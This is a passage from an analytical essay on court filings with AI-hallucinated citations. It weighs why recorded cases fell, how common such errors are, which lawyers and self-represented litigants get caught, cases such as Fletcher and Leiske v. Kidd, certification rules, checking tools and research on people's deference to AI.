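The count falls by 17% even though the number of false filings stays the same. The real fall between the first and third quarters was close to this, at 19%.

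Judges might write less about AI citations as the problem becomes routine. Bloomberg Government quotes Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of Texas, who said her busy court had "scant resources" for finding AI citations or surveying the growing case law about them. But some courts are criticising parties who don't point out their opponents' AI citations, which should bring more cases to light. No published data show which tendency is stronger.

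A shift towards subtler errors would also lower the count, because fewer of them would pass the first stage. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law.

Fatigue may also have lowered the count, since Charlotin runs the project alone. In December 2025 he said that keeping up the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much", though he has automated part of the work, which could have limited the effect. Or lawyers may have become more careful after three years of fines and embarrassing headlines.

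Charlotin's explanation has considerable support. The strongest models invent far fewer authorities than older ones, and more people seem to be using AI in court. Shah and Levy ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. If AI use is rising while recorded cases fall, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings must be ending up as recorded cases, and better models are an obvious possible reason.

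Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that the problem was "not yet self-correcting", though they had tested no model newer than GPT-5.1. Court decisions also come months after the filings they concern. The lawyers for MyPillow's chief executive, Mike Lindell, filed a brief full of errors in February 2025 and were fined in July. Some of the 2026 decisions must therefore concern documents written with 2025 models, and the case count would not yet fully reflect any benefit from the latest models.

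Better models probably explain part of the fall, but the quarterly totals can't show how much. Comparing the types of error would help. If better models are responsible, fabricated citations should be falling much faster than misrepresented authorities. If judges are writing about these errors less often, both should fall, especially in minor cases. Charlotin already labels the errors, so he or anyone who downloads the list could make this comparison.

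### Whether there are "that many" cases

In November 2026 Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Others had made similar arguments. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggested that 719 cases were "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation, and probably still would be if undetected cases were included. Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, compared about 955 such American cases with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023 and got a rate of one in 41,000.

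That figure depends heavily on the total with which the count is compared, and official court statistics give very different rates for federal and state courts. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* cites 633,000 federal civil cases pending in 2025. The roughly 720 federal entries in June 2026 amount to one per 880 of those cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* gives 12.5 million civil cases filed in state courts in 2023. The 340 state entries amount to one per 37,000.

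Neither ratio is a true rate, because each compares three years of entries with a single year's cases, and one uses pending cases while the other uses new ones. But these mismatches are too small to explain a forty-fold gap, and state litigants are unlikely to be so much more careful. The gap probably arises because many state cases involve little legal argument and many state decisions never reach a searchable collection. Pooling all American cases, as Clio does, therefore combines courts that differ greatly in how much of their work Charlotin can see.

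To find out how often AI users file false citations, one would also need to leave out filings in which nobody used AI. The relation is simple:

$$N = F \times a \times h \times c$$

The database records 720 cases from the federal courts, which had 633,000 cases in total. If someone used AI in 18% of that total, a share borrowed from Shah and Levy, the recorded cases make up about 0.6% of the AI-assisted ones. The full share of AI-assisted cases with a false citation depends on how many such cases enter the database. If all of them do, the share is about 0.6%. If one in ten does, it is about 6%, and if one in fifty does, it is about 32%.

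Nobody knows c, and even a is very uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate partly with filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be fairly sure that someone had used AI. Complaints also tend to cite less case law than briefs do, so AI use may differ between the two.

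Critics of the reassuring view focus on c. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks the people in Charlotin's list are "probably a tiny fraction" of the total (Marcus, in *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law*). In December 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing in size" and had become widespread enough for courts to treat it as a core one. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list of confirmed and suspected cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. He had expected technology to largely solve the problem by then and wrote that he "was proved wrong" (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

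Pfefferkorn made her comment during the period of rapid growth, and the later slowdown weakens it, but her point about the burden on courts doesn't depend on growth. In one New York case, a magistrate judge had to research lawyers' misconduct with AI because of five invented citations, when he should have been settling a routine procedural question. A few thousand such episodes can be rare among millions of lawsuits and still waste a lot of judges' time.

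Charlotin's conclusion is reasonable if he means that recorded cases are a small part of all litigation. It does not show that people who use AI rarely file false citations, and his own remark in July 2025 about "many, many, many more" cases is a good reason not to read it that way.

Better reporting would help a little. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal that courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would capture decisions that are hard to find, but it would still miss errors that nobody noticed or that judges let pass. To estimate those, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

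### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn has also used the database to study which lawyers get into trouble. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she downloaded the American entries in October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders. After she removed a duplicate and two cases that were actually about self-represented litigants, 114 remained, with orders from June 2023 to early October 2025. She identified the lawyers from the orders and looked up the size of their firms, but sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone.

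The cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers working alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so 90% were solo or small practices. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty document in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

This carefully describes the lawyers who get caught, but it does not show that small firms make more errors. Showing that would require knowing what share of briefs they file. If small firms file 90% of all briefs, we would expect 90% of the cases to be theirs if firm size made no difference. If they file only 60%, a brief from a small firm is six times as likely to end up in the database as one from a larger firm (90/60 divided by 10/40). Pfefferkorn herself describes the American profession as "dominated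 by small and solo practices", so the real difference could be modest. Even a sixfold difference could partly reflect who gets caught, since a large firm has more people to find an error before filing.

The same caution applies to self-represented litigants. In Vaquill's October 2026 count, they made up 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%), compared with 587 (39%) for lawyers. Hicks reported in mid-November that most cases worldwide involved self-represented people and more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. In the American counts, lawyers have stayed at around 40% of the two groups combined. Pfefferkorn counted 114 lawyer cases and left out 160 self-represented ones, and eDiscovery Today counted 257 lawyer cases and 412 self-represented ones in March 2026. If specialised legal tools were the main reason for the decline, one would expect the lawyers' share to have dropped.

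Shah and Levy found that 16.8% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, had a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term average of about 11%. If the share were the same across all the courts in the American entries, a case with a self-represented party would be about seven times as likely to produce an entry as a fully represented one. The true ratio could be quite different, because the entries also include state courts, where more people represent themselves. Self-represented litigants may also be easier to catch, since they usually face a lawyer who can look up their citations. In Lee's British list, they account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear, but Lee warns that such figures do not establish how the groups' error rates compare.

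## What lawyers must still check

If the remaining errors are mostly subtle, lawyers have to do more than confirm that each case exists. In the June 2026 AFP interview that The Star carried, Charlotin said that besides checking that each citation is real, lawyers must "adapt their verification process to the issues at hand". He presumably meant that they should check more carefully when more is at stake. A lawyer would then closely read the two or three decisions on which an argument depends and spend less time on a citation for an undisputed rule.

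An undisputed rule may need less thought, but lawyers still have to read the case they cite for it. On 31 March 2026, a federal court decided to sanction lawyers who had blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version of a brief. The court held that lawyers need to read the cases they cite, according to Barago (2026) in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*.

### Habits older than AI

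Charlotin blames lawyers' working habits as well as the technology. In September 2025 he said, in Paoli's paraphrase in Fortune, that lawyers delegate tasks to teams, often don't read everything their colleagues collect, and copy and paste strings of citations without proper checks. On this view, AI mainly exposes a failure to check work that predates it.

Recent cases show that lawyers often delegate the checking. In one, South Carolina Lawyers Weekly reported, Judge Robinson fined the local counsel $1,000 for signing documents without checking their citations. (Local counsel are lawyers near the court who act alongside colleagues from elsewhere.) She admonished the most junior lawyer but did not fine him, because his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check the substance. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit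 for citing nonexistent cases. She fined four of them $8,000 in total, barred two from her district for two years, and warned against acting as a "rubberstamp" for other lawyers' work.

These cases all involve AI, so they can't show that the habits predate it. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod's 2026 ruling in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* gives a better hint. It quotes a 1993 note on the federal rule about signing court papers, which says the rule requires litigants to "stop-and-think" before they make a claim, so its drafters were already worried about careless filings. Carelessness is riskier now, because citations copied from a colleague's old brief usually referred to cases that somebody had once read, whereas a chatbot's citations may refer to cases that don't exist.

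### Four checks

A lawyer who wants to rely on an authority has to establish four things. Courts draw similar distinctions. For example, one order published by the New York State Unified Court System lists nonexistent citations or quotations as one charge and cases that don't support the proposition they are cited for as another.

| Check | How to do it | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Look it up in a legal database | *Varghese*, which ChatGPT invented |
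| The quotation is exact | Search the decision for the words | The brief in *Fletcher* quoted *Cooter & Gell* as saying "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices" |
| The source supports the point | Read the relevant part, including the outcome | The same brief said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed a sanctions award, when it affirmed one |
| It is still good law | Use a citator, a service that lists later rulings affecting a case | The trial court's sanctions order in *Fletcher*, which the appeals court vacated on 6 January 2026 |

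The last example shows why the fourth check is separate. In February 2026, a lawyer could have quoted the trial court's order accurately and cited it only for what it said, and still have relied on a ruling with no force.

*Fletcher* also shows how little the first check can achieve on its own. Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misrepresentations in the brief. Fifteen of the quotations and four of the other errors concerned court decisions, but the court didn't say that any of those decisions were nonexistent, so looking up the case names would have exposed none of the 21 problems.

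The remaining two errors concerned the lawsuit itself. The brief attributed a concession to the opposing party, Bridgecrest, in words that Bridgecrest had not used, and it said that nobody had served a formal sanctions motion when Bridgecrest had. Lawyers who use AI to draft a brief must check such statements against the case file, because they can't verify them in a legal database.

People are most tempted to skip the third check because it takes longest. If looking up a case takes one minute and reading the relevant part takes fifteen, the first check takes half an hour for a brief with 30 citations. The third takes seven and a half hours, which is a large share of the time that AI was supposed to save.

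A lawyer also cannot count on the other side to find the remaining errors. In one case, the opponent had flagged one quotation in a motion, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited one from the wrong jurisdiction, or cited one for something it did not say.

### Leiske v. Kidd

The Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from false quotations fixed the second kind of error but not the third. His clients wanted the defendants to pay their legal fees in advance, and a magistrate had ruled on the matter. On 22 January 2026 the clients' lawyers filed a brief answering the defendants' objections to the ruling. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law in it. The next day the lawyer admitted that he had used AI to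 revise the text and hadn't verified the citations, which he attributed to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected version.

A case can be real and still not support the argument it is cited for. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) gave an example in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle. Yet on 29 January the lawyer insisted that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

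The lawyer also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered on 1 July that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations. She held that lawyers cannot delegate their duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to a program. She ordered him to explain who entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal received, whether any lawyer compared the citations with the decisions, and why he deleted the quotation marks but kept the propositions. The firm and the lawyer apologised that month and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

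*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had used it to help draft and condense arguments, then handed the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* records that Will ordered him to pay that amount in November and did not penalise the firm.

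His clients had won months earlier. On 2 February Will rejected the defendants' objections and upheld the magistrate's ruling. This case and *Fletcher* both fit Charlotin's comment to AFP that a lawyer's credibility may be "in tatters" even though the client wins on the merits. In *Fletcher*, Hersh was appealing against sanctions on her colleague Shawn Jaffer, and the Fifth Circuit vacated those sanctions six weeks before it fined her. The Louisiana judge who fined a lawyer for letting Claude correct his brief also granted part of the motion.

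These outcomes complicate Charlotin's idea that models hallucinate more when an argument is hard to make, because the AI tools produced false support for positions that were good enough to win. Hallucinations may be more common when a case is weak, but a strong case does not prevent them. The client may also lose nothing, so any deterrent has to come from how courts treat the lawyer.

### Existing duties and disclosure rules

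Courts could already punish all of this. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, and a similar rule in Delaware, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, which an invented case cannot provide. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies lawyers' professional duties to generative AI tools, including those designed for legal practice. Lawyers must review the output, check the citations, and correct errors of fact and law before they submit it to a court, as White & Case's *Verify guide train lessons from emerging attorney AI misuse case law* (2026) explains.

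English regulators have taken the same position. According to *Using AI as a Lawyer Beware* (Waite, 2026), the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued guidance that took effect in May 2026. The guidance applies existing duties to AI instead of adding new rules, and treats the tool's mistakes as the barrister's own. In June the Civil Justice Council found broad agreement that written legal arguments need no special rules on AI, but it was still considering witness statements. The difference makes sense because anyone can look up the cases cited in an argument, but there is no similar way to check what a witness remembers.

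Some judges require more than the general duty. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of Texas began to require a certificate with each filing. The software developer Willison (2023) reproduced the text in *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Lawyers had to attest either that generative AI had drafted no part of the document or that a human had checked any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Many other courts have since ordered lawyers to disclose AI use or to certify that they have verified the results.

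The Fifth Circuit published a draft of a similar rule for comment. Many of the thirteen comments it received argued that existing rules already oblige lawyers to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, it defended that choice, saying that its existing rules are "well equipped" for such cases, and fined Hersh $2,500.

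The same opinion also contains some of the best evidence for requiring a certificate on AI use. The court had concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misuse, yet Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", and cited Charlotin's database as evidence. Hersh admitted that she had used AI only after two rounds of questions. She first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", but the court searched several websites for summaries that might have misled her and found none. A certificate would have forced her to disclose her AI use at the start or make a plainly false statement. It might also help self-represented litigants, who may never have heard of Rule 11 and would at least learn that they have to check their filings.

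But a certificate depends on the care and honesty of the person who signs it. In June 2025, after a judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly, Hersh swore that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later, she filed the faulty brief in *Fletcher*. Disclosure of AI use also becomes less informative as AI spreads into ordinary search and writing software. If nearly every lawyer discloses it, judges can no longer use disclosure to decide which briefs to examine, and if judges distrust everyone who discloses it, careful users have a reason not to.

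Certifying that citations have been checked seems more useful than declaring what software was used, because it addresses what went wrong. Courts can also require it selectively. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*, issued in April 2025, applied only to a litigant who had cited false authorities. This approach spares everyone else the paperwork, but it comes too late to prevent a first offence.

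Nobody has shown that certificates reduce false citations. Comparing courts with and without them in Charlotin's database would not show whether they do, because judges who demand certificates may also look harder for errors and write about more of them. Charlotin spoke to AFP about the checking, but did not say whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI.

### PelAIkan

Charlotin has also tried to automate some of this checking. In June 2026 he was testing PelAIkan, an AI reference checker meant to help lawyers spot hallucinations before they file. He told AFP that he could not guarantee it would make no mistakes.

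Ordinary software can look up citations and quotations, but judging whether a decision supports a proposition requires interpretation, so an AI checker can make the same kind of mistake as the model that wrote the brief.

The benefit of a checker also depends on whether the lawyer keeps checking citations by hand. Suppose the lawyer and the checker each catch 90% of false citations. If their misses are independent, using both leaves only 1% of the false citations in the brief. If the lawyer stops reading and relies on the checker, this saves time, but 10% remain, as many as when the lawyer worked alone.

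Charlotin has a commercial interest in lawyers' worry about hallucinations because he makes a checking tool. He also advises on legal and data strategy, according to his biography at LLRX. These interests are a reason for caution when he stresses the danger. But he has also made statements that work against his commercial interest. He admitted that his own tool may err, and he later judged that there aren't that many cases.

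### Whether warnings work

Charlotin's advice assumes that lawyers who know they should check will do so, but some don't. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, on learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it wouldn't happen again and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as Scientific American reported. The same month, in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered the lawyer Raja Rajan to pay $5,000 and take more training (Scott, 2026). She warned him not to engage in such conduct before her a third time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

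Repeat offenders don't show how often warnings fail, because lawyers who heeded a first warning would not appear in court for a second offence. Experiments can include both lawyers who heed warnings and lawyers who don't.

Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify its output on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they had trusted AI with mathematics from the start. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines.

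This is more encouraging for lawyers than it first looks. Misrepresenting an authority means summarizing a source inaccurately, and the warning worked on the task that more closely resembles this. But the students did the tasks soon after the warning, while a lawyer may have to remember one months later. Charlotin's database also shows that deadline pressure makes the problem worse.

Penalties may discourage lawyers from deferring to AI in a way that warnings do not. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people leave the thinking to AI. In one experiment, they told participants after each item how they had done and paid them for correct answers. These measures reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

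Courts give lawyers an incentive to check a language model's work but little feedback on its errors. If no one notices the errors in an unchecked brief, the lawyer who filed it usually hears nothing and may conclude that the tool is reliable. Feedback can also be slow. Hersh waited three months for the Fifth Circuit's first questions. Larger fines would strengthen the incentive but would not shorten that delay.

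Caring about the result does not guarantee independent judgement either. In a simulated drone mission, participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Their first answers were mostly right, yet they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, thought they had been "really trying". In another experiment, people classified images with the help of advice that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the advice came from AI, people with a favourable attitude to AI did worse than the others. Attitude made no such difference among those who believed it came from humans. Someone enthusiastic about AI may therefore be a poor choice as the only person to check an AI-assisted brief.

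None of these experiments tested lawyers checking citations, but together they suggest that firms should build the check into their workflow instead of relying on vigilance. Langham (2026) describes a firm that did this after filing an unchecked memorandum written with AI. The firm now requires a PDF of the cited decision for every quotation or parenthetical citation. A missing PDF is obvious before the brief goes out, so the author gets the kind of prompt feedback that helped in the Wharton experiment.

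The PDF proves that the case exists and lets a colleague check the quotation, but it doesn't make anyone read the decision. A firm could also require the author to highlight the passage that supports each point. Rollo's team could have attached a genuine copy of *Perconti*, but no passage in it supported the point they cited it for.
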